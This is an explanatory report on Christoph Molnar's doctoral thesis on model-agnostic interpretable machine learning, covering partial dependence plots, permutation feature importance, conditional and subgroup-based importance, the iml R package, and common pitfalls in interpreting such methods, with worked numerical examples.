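# Christoph Molnar's doctoral thesis "Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning"

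## What the thesis contains and how its methods question a model from outside

*Model-Agnostic Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) is the doctoral thesis that statistician Christoph Molnar wrote at LMU Munich. Its subject is interpretable machine learning, the study of what a machine learning model does with its inputs and why it makes a particular prediction. A model here is a function that an algorithm has fitted to data. It takes the values of some features (input variables, usually the columns of a table) and returns a prediction, such as the price of a house or a patient's risk of dying. Molnar focuses on tabular data and mentions images and text only in passing.

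The most accurate models are often neural networks or large collections of decision trees, which people can't easily read. Such a model can score well on test data and still be unsound, because the test data may share the quirks of the training data. Molnar cites a model that associated asthma with better outcomes in pneumonia, and another that used snow in the picture to distinguish wolves from dogs. Model-agnostic methods are a way to look for such problems without examining the model's internals. They need only some data and a way to get predictions from the model, so the same method works on a neural network and on a linear regression.

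Molnar submitted the thesis on 15 February 2022 and defended it on 6 July. Bernd Bischl, the supervisor, was the first referee, and Giles Hooker and Fabian Scheipl were the other two. Hooker was an apt and perhaps demanding choice, because the thesis cites *Please Stop Permuting Features*, a paper he wrote with Lucas Mentch, and one of Molnar's two central methods works by permuting features.

### The ten papers

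The cumulative thesis consists of about thirty pages of introduction and discussion, followed by ten co-authored papers. Molnar is first author of six and sorts all ten into three groups.

Four papers consolidate existing work in the field. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) surveys the field's history, methods and open problems, and traces its roots to the regression models of the early nineteenth century. *General pitfalls of model-agnostic interpretation methods for machine learning models* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2022) collects ways that users draw wrong conclusions from these methods. The other two papers set out SIPA, a common scheme for the methods, and describe iml, a software package.

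Four more papers deal with two established methods, the partial dependence plot (PDP) and permutation feature importance (PFI). One breaks PFI down into curves. Another generalises it to measure a feature's importance relative to any chosen set of other features. A third computes both methods within subgroups of the data, to handle features that depend on each other, and a fourth works out when PDP and PFI can be used to learn about the real process behind the data. The last group has two papers, one on measuring a model's complexity and one on counterfactual explanations, which list small changes to the inputs that would have led to a different prediction.

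When Molnar submitted the thesis, seven of its ten papers had appeared in a journal or conference proceedings, the pitfalls chapter was in press, and the subgroup paper and the paper on the real process behind the data were preprints. The pitfalls chapter came out on 17 April 2022, before the defence.

A note before each reprint records who did what, and Molnar's share varies a good deal. He wrote the whole survey and designed and programmed iml. He had the first idea for SIPA, but Christian Scholbeck developed it and wrote the paper. Giuseppe Casalicchio wrote all of the paper on importance curves and its software, and Molnar discussed the theory with him.

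### Reading a model's parts or watching its behaviour

With a linear regression, one can read the model itself. Its prediction is a weighted sum,

$$\hat f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_p x_p,$$

and the weight $\beta_1$ is the change in the prediction when $x_1$ goes up by one and everything else stays put. A decision tree allows something similar, since the chain of conditions that leads to a leaf accounts for the prediction there. Molnar calls this analysing a model's components. It does not stop altogether at simple models. Researchers search for images that activate particular units of a neural network, and they check how close to the root a feature tends to appear in the trees of a random forest. But it gets harder as models grow, and Molnar and colleagues point out that a regression with hundreds of features is not very readable either.

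Findings from a model's components also apply only to that type of model. A user cannot compare the coefficients of a logistic regression with the splits of a tree, for example. This is awkward because practitioners usually try many types of model and keep whichever predicts best. A model-agnostic method describes a model's behaviour without examining its components, by changing the inputs and recording how the predictions change. The result has the same form for every model, so a user can compare the PFI of a logistic regression with that of a neural network.

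The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects that people should use models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions, rather than explain black boxes. Molnar answers that this concerns which model to choose, not which methods to apply to it. A list of decision rules, for example, may be easy to read and still not show the average effect of one feature. He is right about that, but it doesn't refute Rudin's main point. Molnar more or less accepts her point, since he holds that every comparison should include interpretable models and that a black box should be used only if it brings a relevant gain in performance.

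### Partial dependence and permutation importance

A PDP, which the statistician Jerome Friedman introduced, shows how the average prediction changes with one feature. Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl (2018), in *Visualizing the Feature Importance for Black Box Models*, use a tiny table to illustrate it, with two data points and three features: (1, 4, 5) and (2, 6, 7). To find the height of the curve at $x_1 = 1$, one sets the first feature to 1 in both rows, obtains predictions for (1, 4, 5) and (1, 6, 7), and takes the mean. At $x_1 = 2$ the two predictions are for (2, 4, 5) and (2, 6, 7). In general, with $S$ for the feature of interest and $C$ for all the others,

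$$PD_S(x) = E_{X_C}\big[\hat f(x, X_C)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat f\big(x, x_C^{(i)}\big).$$

Only two of the four data points in the example come from the table. The other two are recombinations, and the computation doesn't check whether a point like (1, 6, 7) could exist.

Because a partial dependence plot (PDP) averages over the data, it can be flat even when a feature matters a great deal. This happens if the feature raises the prediction for half of the data and lowers it for the other half. One remedy is to draw a separate curve for each data point, called an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. The PDP is the mean of the ICE curves.

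PFI measures how much the quality of the predictions depends on a feature. It needs the true values of the target as well as the predictions, and a loss function $L$, which turns the gap between the two into a number that is larger for worse predictions. The idea is to shuffle the feature's column, so that each row gets a value from some other row, and see how much the average loss rises:

$$PFI_S = E\big[L(\hat f(\tilde X_S, X_C), Y)\big] - E\big[L(\hat f(X), Y)\big].$$

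Here $\tilde X_S$ is the shuffled feature. Leo Breiman introduced the measure for random forests in 2001, and Aaron Fisher, Rudin and Francesca Dominici later extended it to any model.

Molnar illustrates the calculation with a table of which four rows are visible. If those four were the whole dataset, it would go like this:

| Row | Feature value | Shuffled value | Loss before | Loss after | Change |
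|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 0.012 | 0.166 | +0.154 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 8.2 | 0.119 | 1.222 | +1.103 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.044 | 0.208 | +0.164 |
| 4 | 8.2 | 1.9 | 0.920 | 0.478 | −0.442 |
| Mean | | | 0.274 | 0.519 | +0.245 |

So the PFI is about 0.245. The loss falls for one row, the fourth, where the model did badly with the correct feature value and does better with a wrong one. The positive result comes almost entirely from the second row, since the average change over the other three is about −0.04. Four rows are far too few for a real analysis, and in practice one repeats the shuffling several times and averages the results. But the example shows that a single importance score can average over very different effects on different data points.

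### Four stages

In *Sampling, Intervention, Prediction, Aggregation*, Scholbeck, Molnar and colleagues (2019) find that most model-agnostic methods share the four stages named in the title, abbreviated as SIPA. These methods include PDP, which produces a curve, and PFI, which produces a number. The scheme also covers methods that explain a single prediction, such as LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME fits a simple model, such as a linear one, to the complex model's predictions near one data point, and the user then interprets the simple model's components.

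| Stage | PDP | PFI | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Draw data points | Draw data points with known targets | Pick the data point to explain |
| Intervention | Set the feature to each grid value in every row | Shuffle the feature's column | Perturb feature values near that data point |
| Prediction | Predict for the changed data | Predict for the original and the changed data | Predict for the perturbed data |
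| Aggregation | Average the predictions at each grid value | Average the losses and take the difference | Weight predictions by closeness and fit a simple model |

LIME fits SIPA less well than the other two do. Scholbeck and colleagues call it a special case and argue that training a model also condenses data into a function. That is defensible, but a stage that covers both taking a mean and training a whole model does not rule out much. It is probably best to treat SIPA as a common vocabulary rather than a theory of what explanations must be.

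As a vocabulary it does useful work. Scholbeck and colleagues use it to show that two importance measures from different papers are the same quantity, the standard deviation of the PDP: a feature with a flat curve gets a low score, and one with a steep or wavy curve a high one. (They reach this by averaging over the other features regardless of the value of the feature in question. If features depend on each other, an average that respected the dependence would give a different curve.)

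In the SIPA paper, the sampling stage serves mainly to save computing time. The introduction to the thesis uses sampling in a slightly different sense, to mean drawing data from the data-generating process, the unknown process that produces the features and the target. The later description seems better because the choice of data affects the result. For example, a feature's PFI may differ between young and old patients.

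### Importance for single data points

The comparison of stages also suggests how close PDP and PFI are. Both put other values of a feature into existing rows. After that a PDP averages predictions, while PFI averages losses. So whatever one can draw for predictions, one should be able to draw for losses, and Casalicchio, Molnar and Bischl had already done this in 2018. In place of a single shuffle, they pair every data point $i$ with every observed value $x$ of the feature and compute the change in loss,

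$$\Delta L^{(i)}(x) = L\big(\hat f(x, x_C^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big) - L\big(\hat f(x^{(i)}), y^{(i)}\big).$$

Plotted against $x$, this gives one curve per data point, the individual conditional importance (ICI) curve. The mean of these curves is the partial importance (PI) curve, and the mean height of the PI curve over the data is the PFI. Their example has three data points, whose own values of the feature are 1, 2 and 3:

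| Data point | Feature set to 1 | Set to 2 | Set to 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Mean (PI curve) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Each row is an ICI curve except the bottom one, which is the PI curve. The PFI is 0.33 whichever way one averages, and the first data point contributes more than twice as much to it as the third. The zeros occur where a value replaces itself. Leaving them out gives an unbiased estimate, which is 0.5 here. With a thousand data points, the two estimates would differ by only 0.1 per cent.

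Casalicchio and colleagues use a simulation to show that a single PFI score can hide differences between groups of data points. They generate data in which $X_1$ has a strong effect on the target when a third, binary feature $X_3$ is 0, and $X_2$ has an equally strong effect when $X_3$ is 1. They train a random forest on 10,000 data points and compute PFI on 100 test sets. Overall, $X_1$ and $X_2$ look equally important, with average scores of 78.0 and 76.8. Among data points with $X_3 = 0$ the scores are 152.5 and 1.4, and with $X_3 = 1$ they are 1.3 and 151.5. Computing the group scores requires no new predictions, only averaging the existing changes in loss within each group. But someone has to think of splitting by $X_3$, which the researchers knew to do because they designed the simulation. Spread-out ICI curves hint that such groups exist, but don't show which feature separates them.

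The loss can also fall in larger datasets, as it did in Molnar's four rows. In a random forest for Boston house prices, the most important feature was LSTAT, the share of lower-status residents in an area. The average change in loss was negative for 18 of the 166 test data points. Without those 18, the feature's PFI rose from 32.0 to 35.3.

PFI also double-counts interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. If a model uses the product of $X_1$ and $X_2$, shuffling either feature destroys the product, so the product's full contribution is included in the PFI of both. Casalicchio and colleagues therefore propose a second measure based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payout fairly among players. They test it on data where three features and the product of the first two all have the same coefficient. For models that can capture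 the product, $X_1$ is about twice as important as $X_3$ under PFI, and about one and a half times as important under the Shapley measure.

### The iml package

Molnar built iml, a package for the statistical programming language R, along the lines of SIPA's four stages and described it in a two-page article in June 2018, a year before the SIPA paper came out. The article lists partial dependence plots, ICE curves, feature importance, a measure of interaction strength, Shapley values, local surrogate models in the manner of LIME, and a decision tree that imitates the whole model.

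The structure of the iml package follows the scheme closely. A `Predictor` object holds the model and gives it the same interface whichever R library produced it. A `Data` class handles the dataset. All the methods inherit from a parent class, `InterpretationMethod`, which requires each to supply an intervention step and an aggregation step, and programmers can reuse these steps across methods. The package leaves sampling to the user, who decides which data to pass in. This division is reasonable, but the choice of data affects every result, and the user may be the person who least understands how.

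Two similar packages existed at the time, DALEX for R and Skater for Python. Both relied on other packages for the methods, whereas iml had its own implementations under one syntax. DALEX focused more on comparing models. Skater also offered models that are interpretable by design, but it had fewer model-agnostic methods than iml.

Casalicchio has since taken over maintenance of the package. The current version, *iml* (2025) by Casalicchio, Molnar and Schratz, was released on 24 February 2025. It also covers accumulated local effects (ALE), an alternative to the PDP that adds up small changes in the prediction. This version passed the automatic checks of CRAN (2026), the main archive of R packages, on 28 November 2026. The package is still in use, with about 82,200 downloads in a year according to R Observatory, a site with statistics on R packages. The site lists no activity in the code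 repository since the February 2025 release.

### The argument behind the papers

Molnar does not state one claim that all ten papers defend, so the argument here is a reconstruction from the introduction and the concluding chapter. Most model-agnostic methods share a recipe that involves changing data. This produces data points that nobody observed and that may be impossible, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of professional experience. Because the methods share this step, a weakness in it will affect many of them at once. A method that only queries the model also describes only the model, so its results are not yet findings about the world. The field should therefore gain more from sorting, comparing and testing its existing methods than from adding new ones, and Molnar writes that it "needs more rigor, more consolidation".

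Although the methods follow the same four stages, they don't necessarily have the same weaknesses. Each can go wrong at the intervention, but how badly depends on the data and on the particular change. When features are independent of each other, recombined data points are as plausible as real ones. ALE also changes the data, but it moves each point only within a narrow interval, which largely avoids impossible combinations.

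The claim about the world is better supported. In classical statistics, a coefficient represents a property of the population if the model's assumptions hold. A partial dependence plot of a random forest represents no such property until someone defines one. Molnar and co-authors define one in a 2021 preprint, but they need the strong assumption that the model is unbiased to draw conclusions about the population from the plot.

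Molnar says that he deliberately worked on understanding established methods instead of developing new ones, but the thesis does not follow this priority very strictly. Six of its ten papers propose a new measure, estimator, plot or search procedure, although four of those six repair or extend partial dependence plots and permutation feature importance.

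## Dependent features and conditional feature importance

PDP and PFI recombine feature values into new rows, which does little harm as long as the features are independent. Molnar calls an intervention *true to the data* if the changed data follow the same joint distribution as the original data, $\tilde X = I(X) \sim P_X$. Shuffling a feature's column breaks this condition whenever the feature depends on the others. The model then has to extrapolate to feature combinations that are rare or absent in the data.

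Molnar gives two reasons why this is a problem. The model had no training data in those regions, so training did not penalise extreme predictions there. And if a recombined point is impossible, it is unclear what a correct prediction would be. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) mentions a model that uses both gender and pregnancy. Shuffling pregnancy status tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

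The thesis's paper on subgroups, *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (2020), by Molnar, König, Bischl and Casalicchio, opens with an example that one can work out by hand. The feature $x_1$ is uniform between 0 and 1, and $x_2$ is uniform between 0 and $1-x_1$, so their sum never exceeds 1. The model is $\hat f(x) = \exp(x_1+x_2)$, which means that no real data point can get a prediction above $e \approx 2.72$. But the height of the PDP at $x_1 = 1$ is

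$$PD_1(1) = e \cdot E\big[e^{X_2}\big] \approx 2.72 \times 1.318 \approx 3.58.$$

A real data point with $x_1 = 1$ must have $x_2 = 0$, but the PDP averages over every $x_2$ in the dataset. The PDP is also off at $x_1 = 0$, though less visibly. All values of $x_2$ are possible there, so the PDP uses no impossible points. However, the PDP is 1.32 at $x_1 = 0$, while real data points with $x_1$ near 0 have an average prediction of about 1.72, because they tend to have a larger $x_2$ than the rest.

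The plot is arguably still correct, because the model does return 3.58 on average when $x_1 = 1$ is combined with values of $x_2$ from the dataset. Molnar makes this point with another model, which has an extra term that applies only where both features are negative, a region with no data. The PDP shows the model's behaviour changing at zero, which realistic points alone would not reveal. He describes a tension between staying true to the data and staying true to the model. A developer who wants to know how a model will treat unusual inputs has good reason to extrapolate, but the curve will mislead anyone who reads its value at $x_1 = 1$ as the average prediction among real cases with that value.

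Extrapolation matters only if the model contains an interaction in the region without data. In an additive model, the effect of $x_1$ doesn't depend on the other features, so unrealistic combinations of feature values don't change the shape of its curve.

The pitfalls chapter in Molnar's thesis gives three warnings about dependence. The first is about extrapolation, which can occur even with independent features, because an evenly spaced grid for a skewed feature puts many values in the gaps between outliers. The chapter recommends using quantiles or values sampled from the data. The second warning is that a correlation near zero does not establish independence. In the chapter's example, a test based on Pearson correlation detects no dependence (p = 0.415), but a test that also covers non-linear relations does (p = 0.015). The third is that people easily misinterpret conditional methods,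 the usual remedy for extrapolation.

### Two versions, two questions

A conditional method respects the relation between the features. For conditional PFI, the replacement value $\tilde X_S$ comes from the distribution of $X_S$ given the other features $X_C$, and the rest of the formula stays as it was. The conditional PDP works in the opposite direction. It fixes the feature and averages over the other features as they occur at that value:

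$$cPDP_S(x) = E\big[\hat f(x, X_C) \mid X_S = x\big].$$

The subgroup paper compares the versions on the model $\hat f(x) = x_1 - 0.1\,x_2 + x_3$. All three features are standard normal, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.978. The figures below are not from the paper but were calculated assuming squared loss and a target equal to the model plus independent noise. The PFI of a feature is then twice its squared coefficient times its variance. The conditional version replaces this variance with the variance that remains once the other features are known.

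| Quantity | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of the PDP for $x_2$ | −0.1 | 0.978 − 0.1 ≈ +0.88 |
| PFI of $x_1$ | 2 | 2(1 − 0.978²) ≈ 0.09 |
| PFI of $x_3$ | 2 | 2 |

The marginal slope shows how the prediction changes when $x_2$ increases and nothing else changes. The conditional slope shows how the average prediction differs between data points with low and high $x_2$. Data points with a high $x_2$ nearly always have a high $x_1$, so the conditional curve rises even though the model's coefficient for $x_2$ is negative. Similarly, the marginal PFI measures how much the model relies on $x_1$, while the conditional PFI measures how much it relies on the information in $x_1$ that the other features don't contain.

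Both conditional results can mislead. If a model uses two near-copies of a feature, the conditional PFI of each can be close to zero, although Molnar and colleagues caution that each might be important individually. Conversely, the conditional PDP can slope upwards for a feature that the model ignores.

### Shuffling within subgroups

Conditional PFI requires the distribution of a feature given all the others, which is usually unknown. Molnar, König, Bischl and Casalicchio estimate it with a decision tree:

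1. On the training data, fit a tree that predicts the feature of interest from the other features. The target plays no part in this.
2. Sort the test data into the leaves of the tree. Each leaf is a subgroup.
3. Shuffle the feature within each leaf, several times over, and compute the average rise in loss there.
4. Average over the leaves, weighting each by its number of data points.

If the feature is independent of the others within every leaf, shuffling it within a leaf is the same as drawing from its conditional distribution, and step 4 gives the conditional PFI. For partial dependence, the method draws a separate curve for each leaf and does not average the curves, because averaging would mix the effects of dependent features again. The user can read the conditions that define each subgroup, and other samplers offer nothing comparable. Unnecessary splits reduce precision but cause no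 bias. If the feature was already independent of the others, each leaf has the same expected PFI as the whole dataset, with a variance $n/n_k$ times as large, where $n_k$ is the number of data points in the leaf.

The paper uses two kinds of tree. CART, the standard algorithm, splits the data into groups with different means of the feature, so it misses a group in which the feature has the same mean but a wider spread. Transformation trees model the whole distribution and can detect such differences.

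Neither kind of tree can fully remove a linear dependence, because some correlation remains inside every leaf until it holds a single data point. In the model above, splitting the data at the median of $x_2$ and shuffling $x_1$ within each half lowers the PFI of $x_1$ from 2 to about 0.78. Splitting into quarters lowers it to about 0.35, still about four times the correct 0.09 (again a calculation). Deeper trees get closer, but they give the user more subgroups to read, and a tree of depth three can already produce eight curves in one plot.

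### How well the subgroups work

To check the estimates against a known answer, the researchers simulated data from $x_1x_2$ plus the sum of ten features and some noise. They made $x_1$ depend on the other features in four ways and ran each set-up 1,000 times. They compared the estimates with those from knockoffs, which are artificial copies that preserve the joint distribution of the features, and from imputation, which predicts the feature with a random forest and adds a random residual. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimated conditional PFI of $x_1$ with 3,000 data points and ten features, when the model is the true function.

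| How $x_1$ depends on the others | CART subgroups | Transformation-tree subgroups | Imputation | Knockoffs | Marginal PFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Linearly on one feature | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 37.40 |
| Linearly on nine features | 1,032 | 901 | 141 | 811 | 1,548 |
| Non-linearly on two features | 1.18 | 1.00 | 145 | 627 | 1,156 |

The subgroup method wins by a wide margin in the last row but loses badly in the third. However, the non-linear case suits it very well because the mean and spread of $x_1$ depend only on whether two other features are positive, so three leaves are enough to capture the dependence. Dependence in real data will rarely be this simple, and the paper recommends imputation when a feature depends on many others.

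A second experiment used 42 real datasets from OpenML-CC18, a public benchmark collection. The researchers changed one numerical feature at a time and measured how closely the new data resembled an untouched part of the dataset, with 12,210 results per method. The average ranks, where lower is better, were 3.51 for transformation trees, 3.70 for knockoffs, 3.76 for CART, 4.25 for imputation and 6.82 for plain shuffling. Trees of depth two were about as good as knockoffs, and trees of depth three or four did almost as well as fully grown ones. Leaving the feature unchanged ranked best, at 2.50, so a sampler can score well by changing little, and a good score doesn't prove that it has removed the feature's own information.

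The subgroup curves also follow the model's predictions more closely. For a random forest on wind data, the mean squared gap between curve and prediction was 44.8 for both PDP and ALE, and 26.0 for subgroup curves from a CART tree of depth two. On two of the six datasets there was no visible difference. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the subgroup method uses up to four curves while PDP and ALE each use one.

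The application is more persuasive. A random forest predicts daily bicycle rentals from 731 days of weather and calendar data. The ordinary PDP for temperature rises up to about 25 °C and then falls. The tree for temperature splits the days by season and humidity. On humid summer days, temperature has no effect on the predictions and an importance of about zero. On dry summer days, its effect is slightly negative. The ordinary PDP for season suggests that spring, summer and autumn hardly differ, but at equal temperatures the seasons differ much more, especially on cold days.

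### Importance relative to chosen features

*Relative Feature Importance* (König, Molnar and colleagues, 2020) lets the user choose the set $G$ of variables to condition on, whereas PFI conditions on none of the other features and conditional PFI on all of them. The method draws the replacement for $x_j$ from its distribution given $G$ and keeps it otherwise independent of the target and the remaining features. $G$ can include variables that are not inputs to the model.

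The method can expose indirect influence. Suppose that $X_1$ is a protected attribute such as sex. In the researchers' simulation, $X_1$ affects $X_2$ and $X_4$, $X_2$ affects $X_3$, and the target is $X_3 + X_4$ plus noise. A linear regression learns to use only $X_3$ and $X_4$. The importance of $X_1$ is zero whatever the set $G$, which might suggest that the model is fair. But the importance of the other two features changes with $G$:

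| Set $G$ | Importance of $X_3$ | Importance of $X_4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (ordinary PFI) | 4.3 | 4.0 |
| $X_1$ | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| $X_2$ | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| $X_1$ and $X_2$ | 0.2 | 1.1 |

Both features lose importance once the replacements take $X_1$ into account, so part of what they contribute is related to $X_1$. Suppose $X_2$ is a legitimate criterion, such as a qualification. If the replacements already take $X_2$ into account, also including $X_1$ doesn't change the importance of $X_3$, which is related to $X_1$ only through $X_2$. The importance of $X_4$ falls further, which an auditor would want to investigate.

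The conclusions are right, but the numbers are less reliable than they look. In the simulation, $X_4$ depends on $X_2$ only through $X_1$, so conditioning on $X_2$ as well as $X_1$ should not change the importance of $X_4$. The calculated value is 2.0 in both cases, but the reported value drops from 1.5 to 1.1. The researchers drew the replacement values with knockoffs, which probably stayed too close to the originals. An auditor who didn't know the true structure could have mistaken this drop for a finding.

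Zero importance is also hard to interpret, because the model may have missed a relationship. According to *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024), a non-zero conditional PFI implies that the feature is associated with the target given all the other features, but a zero value generally does not rule out such an association.

### Retraining instead of permuting

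Hooker and Mentch would rather stop permuting features altogether, at least with a fixed model. They simulate a target that is a weighted sum of ten features. Features $x_1$ to $x_5$ all have a coefficient of 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ have a correlation of 0.9. For random forests and neural networks, permutation importance ranks $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$ to $x_5$, and often above $x_9$, whose coefficient is 1.2. For linear regressions, it ranks the features correctly.

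Their explanation is extrapolation. Suppose the target depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$. A forest has no data where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low, so some of its trees predict there as if both features were high, and others as if both were low. The forest's predictions in this region therefore depend on $x_2$ although the target does not, and shuffling moves many points into it. A flexible model can thus produce the interaction that makes extrapolation harmful, even when the true relationship is additive.

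Hooker and Mentch recommend either conditional replacement or retraining, which means dropping or shuffling the feature, fitting a new model and comparing the errors. In their simulation these alternatives give the same ranking. But correlation lowers the importance of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with these methods, so they don't reproduce the order of the coefficients either, which was the test that permutation failed. Hooker and Mentch acknowledge this and suggest removing correlated features in pairs as a check.

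The subgroup paper argues that retraining takes a lot of computation and answers a different question, often one about selecting features. This seems right for an auditor. If a bank's model rejects people because of $x_1$, the bank can't defend it by showing that another model could have managed without $x_1$. Retraining may well be the better choice for a scientist who cares more about the data than about one model. The two sides disagree less than the title *Please Stop Permuting Features* suggests. Hooker and Mentch prove that for linear regressions, conditional PFI and shuffling followed by retraining have approximately the same expected value. The subgroup method also requires an additional model, the tree.

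### Causes, samplers and tests

At the end of the thesis, Molnar doubts that any of these techniques, including his own, can resolve feature dependence, which he calls "not a solely technical problem to solve". He thinks researchers should ask why features depend on each other and whether separating them corresponds to anything real, and he suggests causal modelling. In the bicycle data, for example, season affects temperature and not the reverse, so it makes sense to ask about a warm winter day but not about the weather changing the season. Molnar states this opinion briefly and doesn't develop a method. A causal model would help to choose a sensible intervention, but it needs assumptions that the data can't supply, and the prediction model would still have no training data in the empty regions.

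Later researchers have mostly continued to improve the technical side. *Conditional Feature Importance for Mixed Data* (2022) points out that the subgroup approach assumes the data separate into subgroups. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) replaces the single tree with a generative forest and adds a setting that moves the result between marginal and conditional importance.

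In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026, with text dating from a 2024 competition), Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues transform each feature to a normal distribution, shuffle only the part that the other features don't predict, and convert back. They test this on Hooker and Mentch's simulation, taking the conditional importance as the true value. For $x_1$, this value falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9. Their estimates are close to it for linear models and neural networks, and vary more for random forests. The test favours their method, because the simulation uses the type of dependence for which they prove the method works.

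Their results for Boston house prices show how badly extrapolation can distort feature importance. In a linear regression with pairwise interactions, plain shuffling gives the zoning variable ZN an importance of about 220, although the variance of the target is only 84. The new method gives 0.72. For a random forest on the same data, the choice of method makes much less difference, so the harm from extrapolation depends a great deal on the model.

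Statistical tests have taken longer to develop. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) provides inference for a conditional measure based on Shapley values, which had been an open problem. *xplainfi* (2026) presents an R package that combines feature importance with statistical inference. Everyday practice seems to have changed less. According to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, recent releases of widely used software such as TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for tree models, still use the marginal version by default.

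## When a correct description of a model leads to a wrong conclusion

Dependent features are only one reason why people draw false conclusions from correctly computed results. In the pitfalls chapter of the thesis, Molnar and colleagues describe such mistakes and, for each one, recommend a solution and name open issues. The version that Molnar reprints also sorts the fourteen pitfalls by source. Two come from an unsuitable model, five from limits of the interpretation method, and seven from using a method wrongly. Many pitfalls affect several methods because the methods share the stages that SIPA describes.

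### What a model uses and what helps it predict

Molnar and colleagues train a boosted model, a sum of many small decision trees, on 20 noise features that are independent of the target. The best possible prediction is therefore always the target's mean, but the training set is small and the model fits chance patterns in it. SHAP importance, the average absolute Shapley value of a feature over many predictions, is above zero for the features that the model uses, but PFI on test data is about zero for all 20.

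Both results are right. The predictions change with the noise features, which is what SHAP importance measures. But on new data, a noise feature's true value predicts the target no better than a shuffled value, so shuffling doesn't raise the average loss. If an auditor wants to know whether a lender's model uses the applicant's sex, a PFI of zero on test data would not settle the question, because the model could treat men and women differently without predicting any better. A scientist who wants to know which features carry information about the target, on the other hand, should not rely on SHAP importance.

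### Flat curves and chance findings

Another example in the chapter has three independent features, each uniform between −1 and 1, and the target

$$Y = 3X_1 - 6X_2 + 12X_2 \cdot \mathbb{1}(X_3 \ge 0) + \varepsilon.$$

When $X_3$ is negative, the slope of $X_2$ is −6. Otherwise it is −6 + 12 = +6. Each case applies to half of the data, so the slopes cancel and the PDP of $X_2$ is flat. The PDP of $X_3$ is also flat because $X_2$ averages zero. Someone who looked only at the three curves would conclude that only $X_1$ matters. But $X_1$ has the lowest PFI. With squared loss and a model equal to the true function, the PFI is 6 for $X_1$ and 24 for each of the other two features (calculated for this report, not taken from the chapter).

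The chapter recommends drawing ICE curves, some of which rise in this example while others fall. It also recommends a two-dimensional PDP of $X_2$ and $X_3$, which shows the interaction directly, but a user would need to suspect $X_3$ already to choose that plot.

In the chapter's example, the researchers fit a random forest to 1,000 data points and find that the slopes of its ICE curves differ most where $X_2$ is close to 0. They conclude that the interaction is strongest there. That is correct for the forest, but in the formula that generated the data, the two slopes are −6 and +6 everywhere, so the pattern comes from the forest.

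Testing many features can also produce false findings by chance. Suppose someone tests 50 features for importance at the 5 per cent level and none of them matters. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one significant result is $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 92.3$ per cent. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each feature must pass at 0.1 per cent. This lowers the probability to about 4.9 per cent but makes real effects easier to miss. Molnar and colleagues note that tests of feature importance often omit any such correction.

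### Predictors that are not causes

The chapter's causal example uses a linear regression with five features, which is easy to interpret. The coefficients of $x_1$, $x_2$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ lie between 0.32 and 0.35, and that of $x_3$ is about −0.33, so the features have similar weight. The model predicts very well, with an $R^2$ of 0.943, but $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ do not cause the target.

The numbers match a process in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ cause the target, $x_1$ also affects $x_2$, and the target causes $x_4$ and $x_5$. $x_3$ affects $x_5$ but is unrelated to the target. It still helps predict the target, because subtracting its influence makes $x_5$ a better indicator. If all effects equal 1 and all noise terms have variance 1, the best linear model has coefficients of ±1/3 and an $R^2$ of 0.944.

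In such a process, changing $x_4$ would not change the target. Raising $x_1$ by one unit would raise the target by two, one directly and one through $x_2$. This total effect is six times the coefficient of $x_1$ in the model. Removing the three non-causes from the model would only partly solve this, because the coefficient of $x_1$ would then be 1, which is its direct effect and leaves out the effect through $x_2$.

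According to work the chapter cites, a PDP shows the average causal effect of a feature if the model performs well and the other features form a valid adjustment set. Roughly, such a set accounts for the common causes of the feature and the target and includes none of the feature's effects. Checking this requires causal knowledge from outside the model.

### Rudin's objection

These cases strengthen Rudin's objection to black boxes in high-stakes decisions. Every model-agnostic method summarises the model, and a summary can leave out what matters most, like the two opposite slopes that average out to a flat PDP. If the model were a short list of rules, the person affected could check the decision itself.

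But an interpretable model protects against only some of the pitfalls. The regression above is misleading even though it is about as readable as a model can be, which supports Molnar's reply that her objection concerns only the choice of model.

In his part of the chapter, on needlessly complex models, Molnar recommends starting with a linear regression or a decision tree, then trying a generalised additive model, which adds up one smooth curve per feature. He recommends a complex model only if the gain in performance justifies it. The chapter cites a comparison in which simple models often reached more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones, and others in which they did equally well at predicting fetal growth problems or heart disease. Simple models were also competitive in credit scoring, a typical high-stakes decision. These selected examples show that simple models can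 compete, but not how often they do.

Relying on a single model can also mislead, because several models can predict about equally well while using different features. Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect. Molnar and co-authors cite Jiayun Dong and Rudin's study of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants in the United States. Among equally good models, those that relied less on criminal history relied more on race, and vice versa. Low importance for race in one of these models therefore does not show that race is unimportant in the data.

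### From the model to the process behind the data

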